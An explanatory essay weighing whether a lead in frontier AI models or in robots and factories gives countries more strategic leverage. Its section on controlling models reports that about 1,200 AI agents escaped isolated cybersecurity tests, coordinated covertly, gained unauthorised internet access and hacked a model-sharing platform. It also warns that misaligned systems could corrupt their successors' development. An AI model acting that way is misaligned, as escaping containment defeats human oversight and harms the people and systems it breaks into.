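# The strategic value of AI model capability compared with physical automation

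## What is being compared, and what counts as leverage?

Countries and companies now compete over general AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the computers that run them. They also compete over physical automation, which here means machines that do physical work in place of people and the factories and suppliers that make those machines. Governments, investors and forecasters disagree about which asset gives its owner more power, and the answer affects where they invest and what they forbid rivals to buy. The United States and China are the usual example, because the United States leads in the most capable models and China leads in robots. A carmaker that can afford its own robots or its own AI lab, but not both, faces much the same choice.

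### The two assets

A general AI model is a program that can handle many kinds of cognitive task, from writing code to summarising a contract. Developers train the model instead of writing its rules by hand. They run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through specialised chips, and this gradually sets the billions of internal numbers (the parameters, or weights) that determine how the model behaves. Answering users' requests also takes chips, so a firm with a superb model but little computing power (usually called compute) can serve few customers.

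Model capability means how wide a range of cognitive tasks a model can do, and how well. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given date. They often need the largest datasets and the most compute to train, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Leading American developers mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights secret. Most Chinese labs publish their weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models.

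Physical automation is more varied. It relies mainly on industrial robots, which are programmable factory machines, usually arms, that mostly repeat scripted motions. An autonomous robot perceives, decides and acts without a script or a human operator. Both kinds have what *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes as a "brain" and a "body". Most of the suppliers make parts for the body. Motors move the joints, and many contain permanent magnets. Reducers are gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong, precise motion. A factory arm needs only six or seven motors and a fixed power supply, whereas a humanoid robot needs 20 to 30 or more motors, plus a battery.

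The parts depend on machine tools, which cut metal into gears and screws. The US Commerce Department covers imports of both robots and machine tools in a single national-security investigation, to which CSET's *RFI Response* replies. Robot statistics cover only part of physical automation. The main industry federation's figures, as VerWey points out, leave out drones and driverless cars, although both do physical work in place of people.

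AI model capability and physical automation overlap. Chips and data centres are manufactured goods, and their makers need minerals, machinery and electricity just as robot makers do. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, treats the chips and robotic limbs that replace workers as capital goods, which an economy produces in order to produce more. Robots also increasingly run on AI models, including robot foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to control robots in many tasks.

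An alternative to a two-way split is to rate each layer of the AI industry separately. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) does this for eight layers. It finds the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and the two sides at parity in AI models. This approach is more detailed, but it doesn't establish how much a lead in one layer is worth compared with a lead in another.

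For this comparison, it is enough to sort things by what they are for. AI chips, the plants that make them and the data centres that house them count as part of AI model capability. Robots, their parts, machine tools and ordinary factories count as physical automation. The software that controls a robot counts as a model, even if a robot company wrote it. Electricity and minerals belong to neither side, since both sides need them. One odd result is that chip plants, which are among the most demanding factories, are not counted as physical automation. Counting them there would make manufacturing look far more important, but it would not make China look stronger, because China is weak in chips.

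### Four kinds of leverage

Leverage is the ability to earn, produce or deny more than a rival because of what one controls. People who argue about AI and robots often have different parts of that definition in mind, so they don't address each other's arguments.

Profit is the most familiar part. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that closed models have made American AI companies far more successful than Chinese ones at earning revenue directly from model use. Revenue is not profit, though, and this revenue has to pay for a great deal of compute.

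Productive capacity is how much a country or firm can physically make, including weapons. It can differ from wealth, because a country may earn a fortune from software and still be unable to build shells or drones quickly. Binder argues that military power still depends on industrial capacity. He measures growth in physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because full automation would radically change the prices used in the conversion. He also considers physical output the better guide to what is at stake, including military power.

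Power to deny comes from controlling a chokepoint, an input with so few suppliers that one of them can cut off its users. Advanced AI chips are the best-known example, and the United States restricts their sale to China.

Comparing only current size also misses the rate of growth, which can outweigh a large difference in size. Suppose one country's robot industry is a tenth the size of another's, but doubles every year while the larger one doubles every ten years. The smaller industry catches up in under four years.

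An asset can rank high on one of these and low on another. The magnets inside robot motors give China considerable power to deny supply, but probably not much profit. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* estimates that China supplies about 90% of them. In April 2025 Elon Musk complained that a Chinese block on exports of rare-earth magnets had affected production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and had to ask for a licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's robotics ambitions rest on the knife edge of US-China trade relations*. VerWey describes much of the market for robot parts as commoditised, with margins slim enough to deter startups that might otherwise challenge the incumbents. If that holds for magnets, low profit helps keep the chokepoint in place, because few outsiders have a commercial reason to enter the market.

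An open-weight model is close to the opposite case. It may be extremely useful, but once the weights are published, the developer can't take them back from anyone who has downloaded them.

### Three terms from economics

Doubling time is how long a quantity growing at a steady rate takes to double. At 7% a year, that is about ten years. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. At that rate, a country that starts two years late would have a quarter of the leader's production. He and others call this rapid growth, in which robots build robots and factories, an industrial explosion.

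The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) model research as a combination of cognitive and physical work, with an elasticity of one and a weight of 0.7 on cognitive work. On those assumptions, ten times as much cognitive work with the same physical work gives about five times as much research effort, because 10^0.7 is about 5. If the elasticity is one half instead, with the same weights, no amount of extra cognitive work can raise research effort by more than a factor of 3.3. Physical work is then a weak link, a task that is hard to replace and so limits total output however abundant the other inputs become. Much of the dispute over the relative value of AI models and factories depends on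 this elasticity, which nobody can yet measure for future AI systems.

An experience curve describes how unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the fall for solar panels at around 20% per doubling, so three doublings roughly halve the price. Where such a curve holds, whoever has built the most units tends to have the lowest costs. Early production is therefore worth more than its immediate revenue, because it also lowers later costs.

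### The two positions

MacAskill, Moorhouse and Binder argue that model capability comes first, because making a robot dextrous mainly requires better AI, and AI that can do human cognitive work could also run the machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability once AI does AI research, to lead to an industrial explosion.

Luong emphasizes industry, arguing that cheap open models spread through Chinese factories and that the data from their use there may compound into an advantage that American developers cannot easily copy, even if their models stay ahead on benchmarks. Froman, in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, is more tentative, but he too thinks Americans should be less complacent about the value of their lead in models.

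The camps overlap. Binder thinks AI capability sets off the explosion, but the power he describes at the end of it is industrial. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss a case that is awkward for MacAskill's own side, asking whether a country could lose the race to human-level AI and still win industrial dominance.

The leads themselves are also easy to overstate. Chan puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier, while Goujon and colleagues call the two sides level. These views may be closer than they look, since a gap of some months amounts to parity if nothing decisive can happen in that time. By Froman's figures, China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. Yet the Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial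 Robotics* reports that Japanese and European firms still hold about 85% of the market for traditional industrial robots, and finds China more competitive in cheaper and more flexible types. China's lead is therefore over the United States specifically, and it is clearest in the number of robots at work.

### How the two countries define the competition

Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, dislikes calling this competition a "race" because a race has a finish line that everyone can see. *The Bitter Lessons*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that the two countries picture different contests. The American economy has become a leveraged bet on deep learning, the method behind current AI models, and on the belief that compute drives progress more than data or clever design does. Private companies and their financiers made most of that bet, and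 the government added to it.

Ball sees China's strategy as putting AI into robots, drones, cars and other hardware, following the American frontier closely with open-weight models, and working to get today's models to do useful jobs in businesses, especially factories. The hardware and the open models support each other, because a company that makes excellent machines but could never train a frontier model can download an open-weight model to run them.

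Ball thinks the United States has settled on frontier AI because Americans are good at selling software through cloud platforms with the help of clever finance, while China has settled on robots because it is good at mass manufacturing. He expects American robots to be smarter and safer, and Chinese robots to be stronger and more durable because they have better motors and batteries.

He prefers the American bet, but he also says the United States is probably behind in many important areas of robotics. He says that when the administration steers foreign investment into strategic industries, robotics should be near the top of the list and data centres near the bottom, since data centres already have plenty of money. One can think models are the more valuable asset and still want the next dollar to go to robots, though people often conflate the question of which asset is more valuable with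 the question of where to invest next.

Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, begins his October 2025 article with the American view of the contest. Washington tends to see a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as self-improving AI that surpasses human cognitive power and can do real knowledge work. He doubts that AGI is the right finish line. If both countries reach it, perhaps six months apart, he asks what the winner would do in those six months to change its position permanently. People who expect an intelligence explosion answer that six months could be a very long time if AI is improving itself, but Froman does not address that reply.

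In his account, China cares less about the largest models than about spreading smaller AI applications through industry, where AI is an input to production rather than a product. He attributes the American pattern to near-term profits, which in the United States lie in consumer apps and business software. Each government also restricts what the other's strategy needs, with Washington withholding advanced chips and Beijing controlling minerals and magnets.

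Some data on companies support this contrast. In August 2026, the research organisation RAND compared 1,181 American and Chinese AI developers. It found that 61% of the American firms sell only software, compared with 26% of the Chinese firms, according to a summary in Huxiu's *美智库* (2026). But the contrast does not extend to foundation models, which about a fifth of the firms in each country develop.

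Investment is more lopsided. Private funding for AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, roughly 23 times the Chinese figure, according to Stanford data in the German Marshall Fund's *The AI Race Enters the Physical World*. But private funding overstates the American lead because it leaves out state money, on which Chinese industry relies more heavily.

It is unclear whether China chose its path. Chan says that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI, and he attributes their emphasis on efficiency, adoption and robots partly to official priorities and partly to a shortage of compute and capital. Luong regards the balance between preference and necessity as an open question. China's emphasis on factories would be evidence of their value if it could have had the best models instead, but a government that cannot buy enough chips would have good reason to emphasise factories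 either way.

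## Why might a lead in AI models matter most?

The American bet on AI models makes sense if good enough models could eventually produce the factories too. A developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost, so one expert-level system could quickly become a very large workforce. That workforce could do AI research and develop better models, which could then design the robots, factories and weapons the country lacks. If all of this holds, a country that leads in models would eventually catch up in robots, while a rival that leads only in robots may stay behind in models.

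### From copies to factories

A developer can copy an AI model like any other file, but running the copies takes chips, so the supply of chips limits the size of the AI workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that size for a future model as good at AI research as a top human expert. OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, tokens being the word fragments that models read and write. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the daily total by that figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. The paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction.

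The calculation assumes that expert-level models will cost about as much to run as today's models, though they may cost more. Still, chips do not look scarce enough to undermine the argument. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a running list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Robots can't be copied the way software can. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, points out that manufacturers would need years to make millions of humanoid robots even after someone perfected one.

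AI systems already do some AI research. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By August 2026 AI was also doing 26% of research and development work with people overseeing it only in broad terms, up from 1% in March. AI research suits automation because it is mostly digital, often has clear measures of success, and takes place in companies that keep detailed records of their work. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. AI's share of coding is also easier to measure than its share of decisions about what to investigate.

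Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compared this to the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI was rapidly improving itself. He expected robot factories to come later, once AI had solved robotics, and to produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

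The Gulf War is an awkward precedent for putting models first, because the coalition won with weapons that had already been built, and a country with only the designs would have had to wait for factories to make them. Aschenbrenner's best answer is hacking, which might cripple an enemy's forces without new factories. But he conceded that China had a clear path to catching up. He thought that electricity, more than chips, would limit the largest data centres, and that China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. China could also steal the algorithms or the finished weights. So even on his account, China could erase a lead in models through industry and espionage.

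In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely less on a single decisive invention. They estimate that making a century's worth of technological progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, or 10,000-fold after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, where AI does not speed up its own improvement, AI research effort still grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

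That apparently comfortable margin depends on cognitive work being a good substitute for physical work in research. If the elasticity is one half, as in the earlier example, extra cognitive work could never raise research effort more than 3.3-fold, so most of a ten-million-fold increase would be wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative experiments. They also point out that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug trials stayed slow. Their reply works well for technology in general but is weaker for factories, since progress in mathematics doesn't make up for a shortage of gearboxes.

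MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better AI to make robots dextrous (a disputed point) and mass production to make them cheap. People would have to build the first capable robots, with AI designing the robots and managing the work, so physical growth would start gradually. Later, robots would also build power stations and chip plants, which would allow more AI.

### The software feedback loop

The value of a lead in AI models depends heavily on whether AI research speeds itself up. Most inventions speed up research only once. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, presumably including those working on the next photocopier, but this did not lead to explosive improvement in photocopiers.

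AI software may be different because better software adds researchers. If a new algorithm halves the compute that a model needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for the next algorithm. This software feedback loop requires no new chips, so it could run much faster than any process that requires building a factory. The main obstacle is that ideas get harder to find.

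Economists use *r* for the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Growth speeds up only if *r* is greater than 1. Suppose a developer has done 100 units of research in total and its AI workforce now does 100 units a year. The total doubles in one year. If *r* is 1.5, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and the workforce can then do 283 units a year. The next doubling takes 200 units, or about eight and a half months. If *r* is 0.5, efficiency rises by a factor of only 1.4, and the next doubling takes 17 months. The table continues the example, assuming that the efficiency gains from each doubling arrive only when it is complete.

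| Round | Research needed | Time if *r* = 1.5 | Time if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 units | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 200 units | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| 3 | 400 units | 6 months | 24 months |
| 4 | 800 units | 4.2 months | 34 months |

After four rounds, the developer above the threshold has made its software 64 times as efficient in about two and a half years, while the developer below it has achieved only a fourfold gain in just over seven years.

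The size of a lead also depends on which side of the threshold *r* falls. Suppose a rival starts the same process six months later and copies nothing. With *r* at 1.5, the leader's software is 2.8 times as efficient as the rival's when the leader finishes its first round, and about 23 times as efficient when it finishes its sixth, just under three years in. With *r* at 0.5, the leader is never more than 1.4 times ahead. Ord (2026) argues more generally in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

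Chan and colleagues use a formula that separates two kinds of diminishing returns. Software quality, *A*, grows at the rate *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where *E* is research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers working at the same time add to progress, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* is proportional to *A*, the percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β), and *r* is λ divided by β. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research. Each doubling of *A* then takes 76% as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months.

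That value of λ is unusually high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas growth models of this kind normally set λ at 1 or below because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, the 17 months become about 23. That is still fast, so the value of λ matters less than whether *r* is above 1.

The evidence on whether *r* exceeds one is close to even. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of their three ranges extend below one. Chan and colleagues warn that the data come from years when compute was also growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them would raise *r*. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating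 loop at roughly even.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that AI capability and efficiency must each clear a threshold. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is its output per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still left to humans limit progress, while a developer that improves only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks and gains no extra labour. Under the usual single-threshold formula, enough first-year computer science students could outdo the best AI researcher in the world, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

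He puts the return on capability at 3.45 and the return on efficiency at 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded one in 49% of draws. He says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are noisy and come from before AI did much of the research. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws. If efficiency does have the lower return, the developer that gains most from the loop may be the one that runs a good model cheaply, not necessarily the one with the most capable model.

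Even a loop that starts above the threshold will eventually fall below it as software approaches physical limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think these limits are far off, because current models use very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, say the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough for the loop to sustain itself, though they are probably getting close.

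### Raising output through existing workers

Models could also raise physical output before capable robots exist by directing people, which Forethought calls AI-directed human labour. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and an AI system would watch them work and give each of them specific advice as they go. It could use the same data to redesign the flow of work across a factory, or to coordinate thousands of people on a project and adjust the plan as conditions change. None of this needs new machines, so it could spread fairly quickly if workers and regulators accept it.

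Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold in this way. They multiply gains of about 2x from more productive workers, 3x from better-run organisations and 2x from a larger manual workforce, then round the result from 12 to 10. They say they are unsure of these figures, and each figure looks generous.

For individual workers, Davidson and Hadshar's evidence is that American labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour and that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. But someone in the middle of that wage range who reached the top would earn only a third more. Some of the difference between workers also comes from strength, dexterity and practice, which advice can't supply. On a production line where the machines set the pace, a better worker may make no difference to output. AI could in principle take people beyond the best performance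 seen today, which is one of the reasons they give for rounding up.

The factor of 3 comes from the finding that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. A firm can be more productive because of good management, but also because it has newer machines, a better location or more skilled staff. AI advice doesn't provide the machines, and the estimate already includes the improvement in staff. If organisation accounts for half of the gap in proportional terms, the factor falls from 3 to about 1.7.

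The last doubling comes from office workers who take up manual jobs after AI replaces them. Industry, including mining and construction, employs about a quarter of the world's workers, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, so doubling its workforce would require a third of all other workers. The newcomers would also have to share the existing equipment. In British production and construction, workers earn about half of the income. If that share measures how much labour contributes to output, and the elasticity of substitution is one, twice as many workers with the same equipment would produce only about 1.4 times as much.

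Multiplying factors of 1.5 for workers, 1.7 for organisations and 1.4 for extra labour gives between three and four times the current output. That is much less than a tenfold increase, but it would still be an enormous change for an economy that had built no new robots. It would also need far more steel, power and parts than anyone now supplies.

AI-directed labour multiplies the physical output that a country already has, so the same model adds more goods in a country with more factories. This limits the benefit to the country with the best models. That country gains an advantage over its rival only if its models direct workers much better than those the rival can get, or if its firms adopt them sooner. A factory owner may not need the best model if a good open-weight one is available to download.

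### Chips, coordination and time

AI systems that do research need chips for their experiments as well as chips to run on. Testing an idea usually means training a trial model, so ten million AI researchers with no spare compute would mostly be waiting for results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tests whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline analysis they can, which makes labour and compute substitutes. When the analysis accounts for how large frontier models had become, the two are complements, and each is of limited use without the other. Ten years of data on four companies is too little to decide between these results, and the answer depends on whether small experiments reliably show what will work in big models.

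If compute and labour are complements, the standard economic formula puts a ceiling on the speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would raise the pace of software progress only about 30-fold. If labour (*L*) and compute (*C*) have equal weight, research effort is (½*L*^−0.2 + ½*C*^−0.2)^−5. As labour grows without limit, its term approaches zero, and research effort approaches (½)^−5, or 32, times the fixed amount of compute.

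A lead would still be valuable if AI could speed up software progress by at most 30 times. Froman asked what the winner of a race to AGI could do with a six-month advantage. At 30 times today's pace, the winner would make 15 years of software progress in that time. AI researchers might also raise the ceiling by learning to predict the results of large models from small ones, or by finding methods that need fewer trials. The objection is stronger as an argument that the leader also needs a great many chips, since a great model gives little advantage without them if progress depends on experiments.

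A second difficulty is that research may not divide well among millions of copies. Two teams that make the same discovery have made only one discovery, whereas two factories make twice as many cars as one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, written for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they have to try changes, see what happens and try again. Some computations within an experiment also have to wait for earlier ones. A million researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work and learn from each other's results.

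Standard growth models assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which better tools can raise. If those tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies. He suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and watching for when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

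Trammell gives reasons why AIs might coordinate better than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. They also won't leave to found a competitor. But the copies tend to think alike, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

The time each round of improvement takes also limits growth, and frontier training runs can take three months or more. Ord shows that if every round takes at least some fixed time, capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it can't reach infinity by a particular date, even though it does in many of the equations. This is a serious problem for literal predictions of a singularity, but it matters much less for a contest between countries, where the leader only has to pull further ahead.

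### Whether the leader controls the model

A lead in models gives leverage only to someone who can control the models. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chan and colleagues cite the incident to show how misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, could get around containment. They warn that once such systems do AI research, they could also corrupt the development of their successors. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*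 that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

AI may speed up safety research as well, as is often argued, but developers do not yet have a reliable way to use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and recent models have become harder to oversee. Aschenbrenner argued that a large lead is itself a safety measure. A developer two years ahead can stop for six months to check its models without losing its lead, while one that is two months ahead probably can't. The pause still uses up part of the lead, and the developer gets that time back only if its rivals also slow down.

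## Why might a lead in robots and factories matter most?

Better AI models may eventually produce better factories, but people who put robots and factories first think the leading country's rivals could catch up in AI before that happens. Dan Wang, who wrote a bestselling book comparing China and the United States, says people in San Francisco tell him not to worry about manufacturing because AI will solve it. In his letter for 2025, which Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Wang answers that if an American lab built superintelligence, Chinese labs would probably follow closely. He thinks that unless the first lab could win at once, the United States would still need more electricity, a stronger manufacturing base, and companies and workers who know how to use AI.

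Roggeveen adds that the value of being first depends on the kind of conflict. Getting the atomic bomb first mattered a great deal in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, did a country much harm in the Cold War. In a long rivalry, each side's capacity to keep producing matters more than being first.

### Output in quantity

In a long war, how fast a country replaces lost equipment eventually matters more than how much it had at the start. Suppose each side loses half its drones every month. One side starts with 100,000 and builds 10,000 a month, while the other starts with 20,000 and builds 30,000. After two months the first side has 40,000 drones and the second has 50,000. If the war goes on, the two fleets settle near 20,000 and 60,000, regardless of their starting sizes.

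When the European Union tried to supply Ukraine with artillery shells, money couldn't quickly buy output that the factories were not ready to make. In March 2023 the EU promised a million rounds within a year. Although its economy was about nine times the size of Russia's, it had delivered only about half of them by the deadline and did not reach the total until around the end of 2024.

Having twice as many robots in its car plants might not have helped Europe produce more shells, because its manufacturers were short of explosives, hesitated to expand without long-term orders, and had already promised part of their output to other customers. Russia's advantage in shells also did not bring it a quick victory, partly because Ukraine made up some of its shortfall with drones.

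Civilian industry is more useful for making small drones than for making shells, because small drones have more in common with consumer electronics. Sunny Cheung and Nathanael Cheng report in The Wire China that the Chinese military has drawn lessons from the war in Ukraine about the value of large numbers of cheap, expendable machines. Cheung and Cheng regard China's commercial drone industry, led by DJI, as a foundation for rapid military production. When President Trump imposed tariffs on drones and their critical parts in August 2026, he found that American reliance on foreign suppliers limits the defence industry's ability to meet future military needs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Sets New Drone Section 232 Tariffs*.

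Better AI could make up for a moderate shortage of drones, but probably not for a shortage of a hundred to one. In the example above, the side with 20,000 drones would need to make each one nine times as effective to match 60,000 under Lanchester's square law, a classic mathematical model of combat. The model assumes that every weapon can fire at any opponent, so fighting strength grows with the square of numbers. Attack drones that destroy themselves on impact fit this model poorly, so the true figure may be closer to three times.

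The argument is weaker in peacetime, because a country that can import robots doesn't need to make them. The United States has grown rich while importing most of its robots. Domestic production becomes valuable when a war or an embargo cuts off imports, or when a supplier can credibly threaten to cut them off.

### Learning from deployment

Robots at work can produce data as well as goods. A robot has to learn how objects move, how much force to apply and how to recover from errors. Cheung argues in *The Deployment Gap* that this takes data from repeated use in the physical world. More robots yield more data, which developers use to improve the machines. Better machines are less risky for the next customer, so sales rise and the loop repeats. Casado and Neuberger (2025) warn in *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race* that this loop could soon make China's advantage almost impossible to overcome.

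These accounts come from advocates. Cheung wants government agencies to become early customers for American robots. Casado and Neuberger write for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in the field and would gain from the lighter regulation they recommend. But researchers with less at stake accept part of the premise. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists the supply of high-quality training data as one factor that will determine how fast robots improve.

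China's roughly two million factory robots are poor evidence that the loop is already working, because most of them follow scripts. An arm that repeats a 30-second weld around the clock makes the same movement about a million times a year. Recordings of those movements may help engineers predict when a gearbox will wear out, but they contain little about handling unfamiliar objects, because engineers have set up the production line so that the arm never handles any. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's main trade body, expects wide adoption of AI in traditional factory robots to take another five to ten years (*China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*, 2026). Until then, a country can have far more robots than its rivals without having much more useful data.

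Autonomous robots can yield better data, but there are far fewer of them. Cheung reports that Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and that a data and training centre in Beijing had more than 120 robots in over 30 kinds of setting. Robots in a training centre produce varied data, but someone has to pay for them, and an American company could pay for a similar centre. The loop would be much harder to copy if customers bought robots to do work and the data came free.

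The value of extra data probably also diminishes. If, for illustration, each doubling of data cut a robot's errors by a fifth, a company with ten times as much data as its rival would have robots that made about half as many errors. If both companies' data then grew at the same percentage rate, both ratios would stay the same. The leader would pull further ahead only if its better robots won it a growing share of the market. Chinese data is also scattered among many competing companies, whose robots have different hands, joints and sensors, so it may not add up to a single national advantage.

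There is better evidence that scripted robots teach the people who make and install them. Chinese suppliers' share of robot installations in China rose from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Casado and Neuberger describe Green Harmonic, a Suzhou company whose precision reducers perform about as well as those of the leading Japanese and German makers and cost 30% to 50% less. They credit industrial clusters such as Shenzhen, where parts makers, robot assemblers and factory owners work close together and learn from each other.

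Casado and Neuberger say two established firms have 95% of the world market for these reducers. That is hard to reconcile with Green Harmonic having over 30% of the market in China, where factories install more than half of the world's industrial robots. Cheung and Cheng say China still relies on Japan and Germany for some of the best reducers, motors and screws. Subsidies may also explain part of the growth in local suppliers. Still, doubling market share in four years is a large change, and it did not require robots that learn.

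### Spreading a technology versus inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues from history that how countries use technologies deserves more attention than who invents them. He explains why in ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, a podcast about his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. His account of industrial revolutions credits the country that most widely adopts a general-purpose technology, meaning one that almost every industry can use, whereas the standard account credits the country that monopolises the newest inventions in a fast-growing industry.

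The standard account of the first Industrial Revolution emphasises Britain's cotton mills, while Ding emphasises iron machinery, which spread across many industries. He argues that Britain overtook France and the Netherlands because it had more competent engineers with a general knowledge of mechanics, and that heroic inventors such as James Watt mattered less. He also rejects cheap coal as the explanation, because the Netherlands had access to it too by the time iron machinery took off.

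Ding's later cases follow the same pattern. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. A century later, Japan succeeded in cars and consumer electronics but did not overtake the United States. He concludes that the country that came out ahead was always the one that spread a general-purpose technology best, though it was not always the leading innovator.

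A new technology can take a long time to spread. American factories once ran all their machines from a central steam engine, through shafts and belts. When owners first adopted electric power, they used it to drive groups of machines. The large gains came only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit. Ding says it took about four decades for electrification to raise productivity across the American economy.

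The history of electrification also raises a doubt about humanoid robots. They are attractive partly because they could fit into workplaces designed for people, so a factory owner would not have to change much. But if robots follow the same pattern as electric motors, the owners who redesign the work will gain most, and they may then not need robots with legs.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reach a similar view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the pace of that transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capability. This weakens the case for a short lead in models. If companies need ten years to reorganise around AI, being six months behind the frontier may do a country very little harm.

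Ding doesn't expect AI to have a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts it first. He dates the current technology from 2012, when a deep-learning system won a major image-recognition contest, and points out that computers, like electricity, took decades to show up in productivity statistics. The obvious objection is that AI spreads faster than electricity did, because people can start using a chatbot in minutes without rewiring a building. Ding accepts that adoption has become a little faster, but he distinguishes trying a tool from reorganising work around it. He dismisses some Chinese hospitals' announcements that they have adopted DeepSeek's models as publicity stunts.

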